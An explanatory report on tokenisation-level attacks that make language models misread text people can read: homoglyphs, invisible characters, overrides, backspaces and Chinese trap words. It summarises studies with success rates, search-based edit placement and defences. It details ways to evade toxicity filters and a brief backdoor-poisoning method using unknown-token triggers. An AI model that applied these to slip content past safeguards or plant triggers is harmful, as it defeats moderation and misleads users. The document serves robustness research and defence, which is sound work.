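# Tokenisation-level attacks that make a language model misread a question people can still read

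## How a model reads a question and how that reading can be attacked

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, receives a typed question as a list of numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, converts the text into this list. Someone who knows how the conversion works can alter a question so that it looks the same on the page but converts into different numbers. If the model then answers a different question, the alteration is a tokenisation-level attack.

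In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini an old puzzle about jugs. The solver has a full 6-gallon jug of water and two empty jugs that hold 5 and 3 gallons, and must prove or disprove that 4 gallons can be measured out by pouring from jug to jug. The researchers replaced the 6 with a look-alike character, and Gemini began its answer with an 8-gallon jug, the size in the textbook version of the puzzle. The answer is "yes" for both sizes, so a marker who checked only the verdict would miss the error, but the proofs are different. With 6 gallons, the solver fills the 5-gallon jug, which leaves 1 gallon in the big jug, then fills the 3-gallon jug from the 5-gallon one and tips those 3 gallons back into the big jug to make 4. With 8 gallons, the same three pours leave 6 gallons in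 the big jug and the solver has to keep pouring, so a proof written for 8 gallons does not work for 6.

### From characters to bytes

A computer stores text as a sequence of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Two characters can look the same but have different code points. In an example from *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430 in hexadecimal, or 97 and 1072 in decimal. Such a look-alike is called a homoglyph. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) uses Unicode's own term, "confusable", for a character that looks identical or very similar to another but has a different code point. Unicode 13.0 specified 143,859 code points, according to Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), *Between words and characters*, which leaves plenty of room for such pairs. The font determines the shape on the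 screen but plays no part in anything that follows.

A further encoding turns code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual one is UTF-8, which accounts for 98% of the web according to Fijalkow's lecture slides *Large Language Models*. UTF-8 uses one byte for each ordinary English letter or digit and more for most other characters. Latin a stays 97, but Cyrillic а becomes two bytes, 208 and 176, so the two letters have no bytes in common.

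The short question "2 + 2 =" illustrates the remaining steps. It has seven characters, counting the spaces, and so seven code points and seven bytes.

Some tokenisers normalise text, or rewrite it into a standard form, before splitting it. A normalisation rule might turn the wide digit ２ used in East Asian typography into a plain 2, or delete an invisible character. The same rule might leave a Cyrillic а alone, because it is an ordinary letter in Russian. Tokenisers don't have to normalise text at all, and "2 + 2 =" would be unchanged with or without normalisation.

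### From bytes to tokens

The tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, or one or more bytes. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) describe a tokeniser as a set of choices: the size of the vocabulary, the algorithm that builds it from a body of text, the rule that first splits text roughly into words, numbers and punctuation, and the rule that then picks one way of splitting each piece. Developers make these choices before the model's training begins.

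The rough cut differs between tokenisers. Most of those in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) use a pattern-matching rule, but Google's Gemma 3 uses a rule about spaces, and CodeLlama makes no rough cut.

Most current models do the fine splitting with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls the de facto standard. BPE began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle new words by building them from known pieces.

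Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* explains the method with a toy corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. Training starts by splitting every word into single letters, then counts pairs of neighbouring letters to find the most frequent one.

- The pair u + g occurs 20 times, more than any other, so "ug" enters the vocabulary and the first merge rule is u + g → ug.
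- Of the pairs that remain, u + n is now the commonest, with 16 occurrences. The second rule is u + n → un.
- Next comes h + ug, with 15, which gives h + ug → hug.

Training continues this way until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose. To split a new text, the tokeniser breaks it into the smallest units and applies the rules in the order it learned them. For "hugs", it starts with h, u, g, s. The first rule gives h, ug, s. The second does not apply. The third gives hug, s, which are the final two tokens. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, the same process splits "lower", which was not among the training words, into "low" and "er".

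In the simple version above, the tokeniser replaces any character that no rule mentions with a marker for "unknown", and the character is lost. Byte-level BPE, which OpenAI's GPT-2 used, avoids this by starting from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters, so every character has some representation. However, a lookalike character can still change how a word is split. Suppose someone types "һugs" with the Cyrillic letter һ (U+04BB, bytes 210 and 187) at the front. In a byte-level version of the toy tokeniser, u and g still merge, but the rule h + ug → hug does not apply because there is no h. The word becomes four tokens (byte 210, byte 187, ug and s) instead of two, and none of them is "hug". A full-sized tokeniser might have a single token for the two bytes of һ, but it would still be a different token from h.

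Some models use WordPiece or Unigram instead. WordPiece, which Google's BERT uses, merges pairs that occur together more often than the frequencies of their parts would predict. It splits a new word from left to right, taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits at each step. Unigram, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, starts with an oversized vocabulary and prunes it. It then chooses the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities.

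BPE always splits a given string the same way, and that split is called the canonical tokenisation. The vocabulary usually allows other splits too. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that " cat" (with its leading space) could be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at", and that the number of non-canonical splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can feed it any of these splits directly. Someone typing into a chat window can't, because the service splits the text, but they can change the text so that BPE produces odd pieces.

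Each vocabulary entry has a number. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* lists the numbers for the string "2 + 2 = 4" in the encoding that GPT-4o uses. Without its last two tokens, the string is the question above:

| Piece of text | Code points | Token number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | U+0032 | 17 |
| space and + | U+0020, U+002B | 659 |
| space | U+0020 | 220 |
| 2 | U+0032 | 17 |
| space and = | U+0020, U+003D | 314 |

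The seven characters have become five numbers. In the older GPT-3 encoding, the first 2 is number 17, but the second 2 shares a token with the space before it, number 362. The model therefore receives the same digit as two unrelated numbers, depending on what is next to it. A token can also hold only part of a character. GPT-4o's encoding splits the Japanese character 誕 into two tokens, neither of which is a character by itself.

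CodeLlama's vocabulary has 32,016 entries, DeepSeek-3.2's has 128,000 and Gemma 3's has 262,144. Because tokenisers differ in their entries and rules, an alteration that breaks a word badly in one model may leave it nearly whole in another.

### From tokens to an answer

A token's number is only an index into the model's table, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. Number 17, for example, fetches the row for "2". That row is the token's embedding, a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers that the model learned in training. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "democracy". Two tokens that look alike on a screen may not have similar vectors, because a rare look-alike may have appeared in few contexts or in quite different ones.

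The row doesn't contain the token's spelling either. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) described tokenisation as sensitive to typing errors and said it largely ignores the internal structure of tokens. Barolo gives the example of the word "strawberry". Until recently, language models miscounted its r's because they received chunks of the word rather than a sequence of letters.

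The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126). Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and the updated vector is called the hidden state. In the first part of the update, attention, the model computes for each position a score against every position it may draw on, which in chat models means itself and the earlier ones. The model then sums the content of those positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and adds the result to the current vector. In the second part, a small network transforms each position's vector separately, and the model adds that result too. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the original token's contribution stays available as context accumulates.

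Barolo illustrates the effect with the word "bank", which starts with the same embedding in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". By the last layer, its hidden states in the two sentences are very different, because one includes information from "river" and the other from "money" and "deposited".

The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text until it produces a token that means "stop". After "2 + 2 =", a competent model should give most of the probability to a space and, on the next run, to 4. These are tokens 220 and 19 in GPT-4o's encoding. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

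An odd token therefore does not always cause a misreading. Its embedding may carry little useful information, in which case the hidden state at that position depends heavily on the neighbouring tokens. The model can often recover the right character from them and answer as it would have without the change, but they can also lead it to the wrong one. In the jug puzzle, the wording around the altered 6 goes with an 8 in textbooks and on websites, and Alexander and colleagues attribute Gemini's answer to that familiarity. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the answers and did not examine any hidden states.

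### What counts as an attack

Call the displayed question q. A change to the encoding or the splitting of q is a tokenisation-level attack on a given model if all of the following hold:

1. A person reads the altered text as q.
2. The model answers the altered text as if it had read something other than q.
3. The model reads q correctly when someone types q in ordinary characters.

Condition 1 rules out changes to the question itself. If someone visibly replaces a 6 with a 9, both people and models will read a new puzzle. Such changes to visible wording or content are semantic-level attacks, a separate subject. Condition 2 rules out the many cases in which the model recovers the intended character. It also rules out cases in which the model says a symbol is illegible and asks what it should be, because the model is then being unhelpful but not answering a different question.

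Condition 3 is the easiest to forget. If a model gets the doctored jug puzzle wrong, the look-alike may have misled it, but the model may also be unable to solve jug puzzles, or it may have read the 6 correctly and made an arithmetic mistake. Without a trial of the same question in ordinary characters, a tester can't tell these explanations apart, and could make any alteration seem to work by picking hard enough questions.

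For the puzzle above, the right comparison is the 6-gallon question with an ordinary 6, not the 8-gallon original, which may have appeared many times in the model's training data when the 6-gallon variant never did. Because answers vary by chance, several fresh attempts at each version are better evidence than one success on the clean version and one failure on the altered one. A tester generally sees only answers, so in practice "reads q correctly" means "solves q as stated". If the model also fails on the clean version, the trial can't show whether the alteration had an effect.

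When an attack succeeds, the wrong reading takes one of three forms, and the homework problems of Alexander and colleagues include an example of each. The model may have **skipped** a character, as when a question about the product of 7x and y, with a doctored 7, got a proof about x and y. It may have **replaced** the character with what it expected, as with the 8-gallon jug. Or it may have **misread** the character as another symbol, as when ChatGPT took a look-alike of 7 for π and solved a series full of π's. These labels describe the answer and don't identify its cause. Dropping the 7 from 7x also restores the textbook problem, so expectation may explain the skipped character as well as the replaced one.

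People make such changes for different reasons. Alexander and colleagues write as teachers. They think software that flags AI-written homework is unreliable and that a false accusation of cheating is traumatic for the student, so they would rather make the copied answer wrong than try to detect it. They assume the student will paste the question into a chatbot, since a student who retypes it would unknowingly restore the ordinary characters.

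Researchers make the same edits to test how well a system withstands them. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), for example, inserts invisible zero-width spaces between letters and replaces ordinary letters with full-width versions and Cyrillic look-alikes.

Others only want a system to make a mistake. People used homoglyphs against spam filters and phishing detectors long before chatbots, and more recently have used them to get hate speech past social media filters and machine-written text past AI-text detectors. The target is usually a classifier that sorts text rather than a model that answers questions, but the method relies on the same difference between what a person reads and what the program receives.

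## Look-alike and invisible characters

Several kinds of character can change how a word is stored without changing how it looks, and tokenisers treat them very differently. Some never reach the model, while others split the word into pieces or turn it into a different word.

### One word, six edits

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, asked Google Translate for the Russian of "paypal" and got "PayPal". When they replaced the Latin a with a Cyrillic а, they got "папа", which means "father". A look-alike is only one of at least six ways to alter the word:

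- A homoglyph takes the place of a letter, as the Cyrillic а does here.
- A zero-width space goes between two letters and takes up no room. It exists to mark places where a line may break.
- A combining accent attaches to the letter before it. This one is visible, because the a becomes á.
- A variation selector requests a particular form of the character before it, such as the colour version of an emoji. After an ordinary letter it normally has no visible effect.
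- A right-to-left override makes the characters after it display from right to left, which helps people who mix Hebrew or Arabic with English. The attacker puts the override first and then the word spelled backwards, "lapyap", and the screen turns it round again.
- A backspace deletes the character before it. The attacker adds a stray letter followed by a backspace, and software that obeys the backspace displays neither.

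A toy byte-level BPE tokeniser has learned three merge rules in this order: p + a → pa, pa + y → pay, pa + l → pal. It splits the ordinary word "paypal" into "pay" and "pal". In the table, codes such as D0 are hexadecimal bytes that match no rule. The last column shows what remains of the word after the cleaning step that a lower-case BERT model applies before splitting.

| Edit | Bytes | Toy tokens | After BERT's cleaning |
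|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70 61 79 70 61 6C | pay, pal | paypal |
| Cyrillic а for the first a | 70 D0 B0 79 70 61 6C | p, D0, B0, y, pal | pаypal, still with the Cyrillic а |
| zero-width space after the first a | 70 61 E2 80 8B 79 70 61 6C | pa, E2, 80, 8B, y, pal | paypal |
| combining acute accent after the first a | 70 61 CC 81 79 70 61 6C | pa, CC, 81, y, pal | paypal |
| variation selector after the first a | 70 61 EF B8 8F 79 70 61 6C | pa, EF, B8, 8F, y, pal | paypal |
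| right-to-left override, then the word backwards | E2 80 AE 6C 61 70 79 61 70 | E2, 80, AE, l, a, p, y, a, p | lapyap |
| x and a backspace after the first a | 70 61 78 08 79 70 61 6C | pa, x, 08, y, pal | paxypal |

All six edits remove the token "pay" and raise the count from two tokens to between five and nine. These splits are only illustrative, since a full-sized tokeniser may have a single token for the bytes D0 B0 or for the zero-width space.

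The characters also have to reach the model intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested invisible characters and homoglyphs over SMS and its successor RCS. Both kinds arrived unchanged and looked the same on Android and iOS. Backspaces are harder to deliver because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, as Boucher and colleagues point out. An attacker usually has to submit the bytes directly to the model instead of relying on someone to copy and paste them.

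### What tokenisers skip and what they keep

Some tokenisers skip some of these characters, which often makes the attack fail.

BERT's tokeniser removes the most characters, because it cleans the text first. The cleaning code in Hugging Face's tokeniser library (docs.rs, *tokenizers 0.22.2*) deletes every character that Unicode classes as a control or format character, except tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. The deleted characters include the backspace, which is a control character, and the zero-width space, soft hyphen and right-to-left override, which are format characters. If the model works in lower case, the code also separates accents from their letters and deletes all "nonspacing marks", a class that includes combining accents and variation selectors.

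Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes the same default as the code, which removes accents only when lower-casing is on, and Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer* lists the same steps for the reference version of BERT. A BERT model that distinguishes capitals therefore keeps accents and variation selectors by default, and every version keeps the Cyrillic а.

Deleting a zero-width space leaves the model with the word that people see, but deleting an override or a backspace doesn't, because those characters change how nearby letters are displayed. Without the override, the letters are still in reverse order and the model receives "lapyap". Without the backspace, the stray x remains and the model receives "paxypal". To recover the displayed word, the cleaning step would have to apply the character's effect before deleting it.

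Even two implementations of the same model's cleaning step can differ. TensorFlow's *text.FastBertNormalizer* replaces control characters with spaces instead of deleting them. If it counts the zero-width space as a control character, as the Hugging Face code does, "paypal" with a zero-width space after "pa" becomes "pa ypal", which the tokeniser treats as two separate words.

Older tokenisers had a fixed list of words and gave everything else the same "unknown" token. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) reports that most systems built on recurrent networks, the main design for language before BERT's generation, worked this way. Replacing one letter with a Cyrillic look-alike therefore turns the whole word into an unknown token, which shows only that some word was there. An attacker who controls the training data can exploit this by training a model to give a chosen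 answer whenever the input contains a run of unknown tokens, and can later produce such a run with look-alikes that no human inspector notices.

According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, a character outside the model's dictionary produces either an unknown token or the wrong pieces. In WordPiece, a tokeniser that splits words into pieces, the result for "pаypal" spelled with a Cyrillic а depends on whether the vocabulary includes that letter. If it does, the model gets a few short pieces around the Cyrillic letter. If not, the usual implementation replaces the entire word with the unknown token.

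Byte-level tokenisers such as GPT-2's lose nothing, because they assign a symbol to every byte, as the documentation of OCaml's *package brot* describes. Unless the developers add a cleaning step before the tokeniser, the zero-width space and the Cyrillic а both reach the model in full, and any skipping happens later, in the model's layers. The skipped 7 in the homework problem about 7x and y may be an example. If the chatbot had a byte-level tokeniser and no cleaning step, its input included the bytes of the look-alike, and the 7 was lost only afterwards.

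### Tests on earlier models

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, tested look-alikes on models that answer a question by marking a stretch of words in a passage. The questions came from SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions mostly about Wikipedia passages, and TriviaQA, a larger set of trivia questions. The researchers replaced 25% of the characters in each passage with look-alikes from a Unicode list. They did not alter the questions or the part of each passage containing the answer. The experiment therefore tests how well models read a passage, not whether they misread the question.

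For comparison, they also swapped 25% of the words for words with similar vectors in a second condition, and paraphrased the sentences in a third. Models trained on clean text made the most errors on look-alikes, fewer on swapped words and fewest on paraphrases. By contrast, human readers could not tell the look-alike passages from the originals, but found that the word swaps changed the meaning of about a third of the passages.

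Training on altered text reduced the errors caused by look-alike characters, and the proportion of altered passages made little difference. For example, one SQuAD question asked what the West had used to justify control over eastern territories. When the passage contained look-alikes, a model trained on clean passages answered "here" instead of "Orientalism". Two copies of the model, trained with half and all of the passages altered, answered correctly. BERT made fewer errors than the other model, which used ELMo to build word vectors from characters. Look-alikes also lowered the models' confidence in their answers more than the other edits did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unknown words, which fits their remark that one altered character gives the machine a completely different word.

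*Bad Characters*, by Boucher and colleagues, tested eight models, five open-source and three commercial, on translation, toxic-comment detection, textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), finding names in text, and identifying emotions. The attacks used homoglyphs, three invisible characters (the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner), right-to-left overrides and backspaces, with at most five edits per sentence.

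A search program chose where to place the edits in each sentence. It started with 32 random placements and improved them over up to 10 rounds, keeping those that did the most damage. It needed only the model's outputs, so it also worked on commercial services. Against Facebook's English-French translation model, the search took about seven minutes per sentence.

A single edit was often enough to degrade the output badly, and three made most of the models useless. With five, the researchers could push a model towards a label of their choice:

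- On entailment, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts. One of the three target labels was always the correct one, so the rate would have been about 33% with no edits at all. When the program could see only the chosen label and not the probabilities, it still reached 79.6%.
- On emotions, the figure was 79.2% with six possible labels.
- On names, they succeeded in up to 90.2% of attempts, but they counted a success whenever at least one token got the target label. A sentence that already contained a person's name would count as a success for "person" without any edit.

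These rates apply to an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts at each sentence. Someone who tries only once, by adding five odd characters to a question, should succeed less often.

In one example, the sentence displayed as "Send money to account 1234" was stored with a right-to-left override followed by 4321, and the French translation gave the account number as 4321. The model correctly translated the text it received, so a more capable model could easily give the same translation. In another example, stray letters and backspaces cut the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%.

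Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity detector, the BERT model that finds names or the model that identifies emotions, which uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Homoglyphs, overrides and backspaces did work on all three, and cut the performance of IBM's detector by up to 75%. Boucher and colleagues guessed that either the training data contained invisible characters or the tokenisers ignored them. The BERT code supports the second explanation, at least for the two BERT-type models. Its cleaning step deletes format characters, which include all three invisible characters in the experiment. It also deletes overrides and backspaces, but leaves the reversed or stray letters behind, so those edits still work.

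*Fact-Saboteurs* used the same search against a BERT-based fact-checker. The edits often fell on names and main verbs, presumably because the model could not match the evidence to the claim without them. This suggests that an edit's position may matter as much as the number of edits.

Boucher and colleagues tested a defence that turns the altered text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. They ran it on the 500 altered sentences they had made for each kind of edit against the Facebook model. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, overrides or backspaces, and most that used homoglyphs. But the software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the translation score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%.

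### The Intel study

*Antares-Smaug*, which two Intel researchers published in November 2026, has the most detailed recent measurements. Its target is Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of options with descriptions, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Laya is built on ModernBERT-large, has 421 million parameters and can take in 512 tokens at a time.

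The researchers used 566 items, each with 3 to 12 possible labels. One item is the review "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service.", with labels such as "neutral". A language model wrote the texts and the correct labels, and a second model agreed with 94 to 99% of the labels in the full test files. The main results are for a version of Laya that the researchers had trained further on 2,818 examples. It got 87.1% of the unaltered items right, and the researchers measured losses only on the items it got right. This meets the third condition in the definition of an attack, that the model can answer the question when it is written in ordinary characters.

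| Edit | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selector after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Soft hyphen, at a rate of 30% | 41.0% |
| Zero-width space after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
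| Greek look-alikes, at a rate of 30% | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes, at a rate of 10% | 5.7% |
| Message hidden in invisible "tag" characters | 2.8% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

Despite its name, ModernBERT evidently doesn't clean text as the original BERT does. If it did, the zero-width spaces would have cost nothing.

Edits that increase the number of tokens more generally make the model lose more answers. When the researchers ranked 16 character edits by token growth and again by answers lost, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical order. It was 0.95 for Laya as released and 0.93 for a multilingual version. The researchers had wrongly predicted that look-alikes would do more harm than invisible characters at the same rate. A Cyrillic а replaces a letter, while a zero-width space is added to the existing letters.

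The 2.6% for the right-to-left override shows that one extra control character does little harm, but it doesn't measure the effect of the trick that changed the account number. According to the researchers, the override has little effect because it leaves the tokens alone. They therefore can't have reversed the letters, as Boucher and colleagues did, because that would have broken almost every word. Full-width letters are visibly wide and combining accents add visible marks, so the researchers' claim that a reader can't see any of the edits is too strong, although people can usually read both.

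#### Does the window explain the loss?

An edit that adds many tokens breaks many words, but it also makes the text longer, sometimes too long for the window. Laya puts the question and the options first, so the end of the text gets cut off. The correlation of 0.96 therefore does not show whether the answers were lost because of the broken words or the missing text.

If each letter and each zero-width space takes one token, the 34-character review above would need 68 tokens, which fits easily within the 512-token limit. A text of 250 characters would need 500, leaving almost no room for a question and up to 12 options with descriptions, so the ends of longer items could well have been cut off. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports truncation rates for a detector of machine-written text with the same limit. The detector truncated 99.4% of the texts with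 zero-width spaces and 87.3% of those with homoglyphs, but only 5.2% of the clean ones. Both edits were very dense, and the texts in that study may have been longer than Laya's, so the percentages don't apply directly here.

In another experiment, the Intel researchers added irrelevant but ordinary sentences after the text, so all of the original text stayed inside the window. Adding a hundred words reduced the number of right answers by 17%, and adding three hundred reduced it by 16%. Extra length therefore does harm even when nothing is cut off, but tripling it made no difference. Length alone can't account for the 72% loss from the worst character edits. The rest could come from broken words or missing text, which the study does not separate. Counting the losses only among items that still fit into the window after the edit would help to separate them. Until someone does this, the 72%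 is an upper limit on the damage from broken words in this test.

#### Sanitisers and further training

The researchers tried two sanitisers, programs that rewrite the text before the model receives it. They designed the first using only some of their attacks, including zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes, and then froze it. They tested it on held-out Unicode edits, such as soft hyphens, variation selectors, full-width letters and Greek look-alikes. It reduced the average loss from these edits from 34.9% to 23.7%.

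The second sanitiser removed all control and format characters, variation selectors and accents on Latin letters, and converted full-width, Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to ordinary letters. It cut the loss from 34.9% to 1.5%, with no measurable change in accuracy on clean text. For Laya as released, the loss fell from 36.2% to 2.3%. However, the researchers wrote this sanitiser knowing the full list of attacks, so its result is close to the best such rules could do. The first sanitiser's results show what happens when an attacker finds a character that isn't on the list.

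Further training did much less. The researchers added 761 altered examples to the usual 2,818 and compared the result with a control model that had seen 761 unaltered copies instead. The fall "from 25% to 20%" that the abstract reports for character edits is an average over the Unicode edits and the floods of irrelevant sentences. For the Unicode edits alone, the loss started at 34.7% and fell by 3.0 points. Training only on character noise (typos, capitals, zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes) reduced that loss by 3.7 points, and reduced the loss from the noise itself by only 5.8 points. The mixed training cut the success rate of injected sentences, such as instructions to choose a particular option, from 33% to 3%.

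These results look worse than those of Wu and colleagues, whose models did benefit from training on look-alikes. The studies differ in too many ways to say firmly why, but the share of altered training data may matter. Wu and colleagues altered at least half of the training passages, whereas altered examples made up about a fifth of the Intel training set. Wu and colleagues also tested on the kind of edit they had trained on.

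A third defence tries to flag suspicious answers without changing the text or the model. Low confidence was a fairly good sign of a successful Unicode edit. The best of six confidence measures scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacked from unattacked items. In practice, though, this check would raise too many false alarms. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms on familiar kinds of item gave 15% on unfamiliar ones. Another check deleted the names of the options from the text and looked for a change in the answer. It caught injected sentences very well, but was no better than chance on a mix of Unicode edits and floods.

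These results come from one small model that picks its answers from a list, tested on synthetic texts, and the researchers make no claim about models that write their answers. A large chat model's training data may include far more examples of odd characters, and the model can use many more layers to repair a broken word.

### Chat models

Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4o on program code. They showed the model a piece of JavaScript and a description and asked whether the two matched, with "Yes" or "No" as the only permitted answers. They used 300 pairs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and the right answer was always "Yes". They altered between 20% and 100% of the code and left the description alone. The older GPT-3.5 model, from June 2023, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, gave these shares of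 right answers:

| Edit | GPT-3.5, 20% altered | GPT-3.5, 100% altered | GPT-4o, 20% altered | GPT-4o, 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left override | 72.7% | 16.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 65.7% | 47.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Stray letter and backspace | 60.3% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Homoglyph | 86.7% | 67.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Both models got every unaltered pair right. The homoglyph row is not quite comparable with the others, because its percentages refer only to characters that have an exact look-alike.

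GPT-3.5's score fell as the edits increased, as one would expect if the code became steadily harder for it to follow. GPT-4o's score fell from 100% to about 1% at the mildest setting and stayed there. Wen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o detects special characters and then answers "No" by a fixed rule. That would explain the sudden drop, but the model may instead answer "No" whenever it can't follow the code. "No" may also be a reasonable answer, since code full of Cyrillic letters or stray backspaces often won't run and so doesn't do what the description promises.

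The experiment can't settle this, as the researchers partly acknowledge. It included no altered pairs for which "No" was the right answer, and the model's one-word replies gave no reasons. If GPT-4o noticed the odd characters, it wasn't misreading the code, and its near-zero scores aren't evidence of a successful attack as this report defines it. Asking the model to write out the code it had received would have been more informative.

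Both models are now old. A partial search for tests of such edits on the large chat models of 2026 found only the homework study by Alexander and colleagues, though others may exist. They write that the most popular chatbots recognise many homoglyphs and replace them with the ordinary characters, but that some still get through. To find those, they asked a chatbot about each candidate and kept the ones it could not identify. This is a sensible way to prepare an attack, but it doesn't show how often a look-alike chosen without such a check would succeed.

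## Text split into tokens in the wrong places

A tokeniser can split a question in the wrong places even when all its characters are ordinary. Without the space, "moves table" becomes "movestable", and a tokeniser may pick out the word "stable". Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, call "stable" a trap word here because it is a vocabulary entry that spans the boundary between two intended words. Their Adversarial Dataset for Tokenizer (ADT) consists of sentences with trap words, each followed by a question that the model can answer only if it reads the sentence correctly.

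### How trap words work

To build such a sentence, the researchers choose a trap word from a model's vocabulary and add letters before it, after it or on both sides, so that the letters at its edges also belong to other words:

| Letters added | Text | Tokeniser's split | Intended words |
|---|---|---|---|
| before "stable" | movestable | move, stable | moves, table |
| after "driven" | drivenothing | driven, othing | drive, nothing |
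| on both sides of "this" | sixthisland | six, this, land | sixth, island |

BPE makes this kind of mistake because it applies its merge rules in a fixed order, regardless of meaning. The pair s + t is very common in English, so a rule that joins them would come early. Once the s in "movestable" has joined the t, it can no longer join "move", so later rules build "move" and "stable".

WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches from the left, so it would correctly split "movestable" into "moves" and "table", as long as the vocabulary has no longer entry that fits. It would also correctly split "sixthisland" into "sixth" and "island". But it would split "drivenothing" after "driven" instead of "drive", because "driven" is longer. An attacker therefore needs to know the algorithm as well as the vocabulary.

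### Why Chinese is more exposed

English tokenisers usually cut text at spaces before they learn any merges (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Are you going to finish that?*), so no token covers parts of two words with a space between them. To set a trap in English, the attacker has to delete the space, and the reader can see that it is missing. Wang and colleagues add that English prefixes and suffixes give a tokeniser sensible places to cut a long word.

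Chinese has no spaces between words, so a tokeniser can join the end of one word to the start of the next in a correctly written sentence. In one ADT item, the question is whether 低脂肪酸奶, "low-fat yoghurt", is milk or yoghurt. The phrase combines 低脂肪 (low-fat) and 酸奶 (yoghurt), but its middle three characters, 脂肪酸, mean "fatty acid". If the tokeniser groups those three, the character left at the end is 奶, "milk". Another item contains a warning that eating a lot of grapes will make your teeth hurt. The word for grapes, 葡萄, comes right before the word for teeth, 牙, and together they form 葡萄牙, "Portugal".

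German has a milder form of the problem because it runs words together into compounds. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) is made of "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow), but in an example from Xu and colleagues, a tokeniser splits it into "E", "igel" (hedgehog) and "b".

Xu and colleagues measured how often a word boundary falls inside a token. In 1,000 entries from Chinese Wikipedia, this happened between 14% and 25% of the time, depending on the tokeniser, and in German between 3% and 38%. Most of these tokens are probably harmless, since models can read Chinese despite them. The Chinese for "is a", 是一个, is often a single token that holds two whole words. A trap word, by contrast, takes only part of at least one neighbouring word, and what is left over may mean something else.

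### Building the dataset

Wang and colleagues wrote the first part of ADT by hand. They chose 11 trap words from each of four Chinese vocabularies and 7 from each of two English ones, which gave 44 Chinese items and 14 English ones. The second part is automatic and only in Chinese:

1. They took the 24,953 Chinese entries in the vocabulary of Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and looked for pairs of words whose junction spells a third entry. The leftover pieces also had to be entries, and the joined pair could not be one. This gave 1,764,692 pairs.
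2. They drew 8,000 pairs at random and had GPT-4 write a sentence and a question for each.
3. They kept an item if the trap word was a token both in the sentence and in the model's answer. Because answers vary by chance, they ran this filter three times, and 894 items remained.
4. They checked these by hand for natural wording and kept 231.

In one of GPT-4's sentences, a man says he would feel very lucky if he won the slot machine. The last character of "slot machine" (老虎机) and the first of "would feel" (会觉得) together form "chance" (机会). The question asks what he would have to win and how he would feel if he did.

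The models gave these shares of wrong answers. The figures for open models come from copies that the researchers ran themselves.

| Model | English, by hand (14 items) | Chinese, by hand (44 items) | Chinese, automatic (231 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.29% | 61.36% | 32.47% |
| GPT-4 | 57.14% | 50.00% | 38.53% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.29% | 61.36% | 42.86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.86% | not tested | not tested |
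| Llama-3-70B | 64.29% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen-7B | not tested | 90.91% | 80.09% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | not tested | 79.55% | 40.26% |
| Qwen2.5-max | not tested | 88.64% | 32.47% |
| ERNIE-3.5 | not tested | 63.64% | 22.08% |

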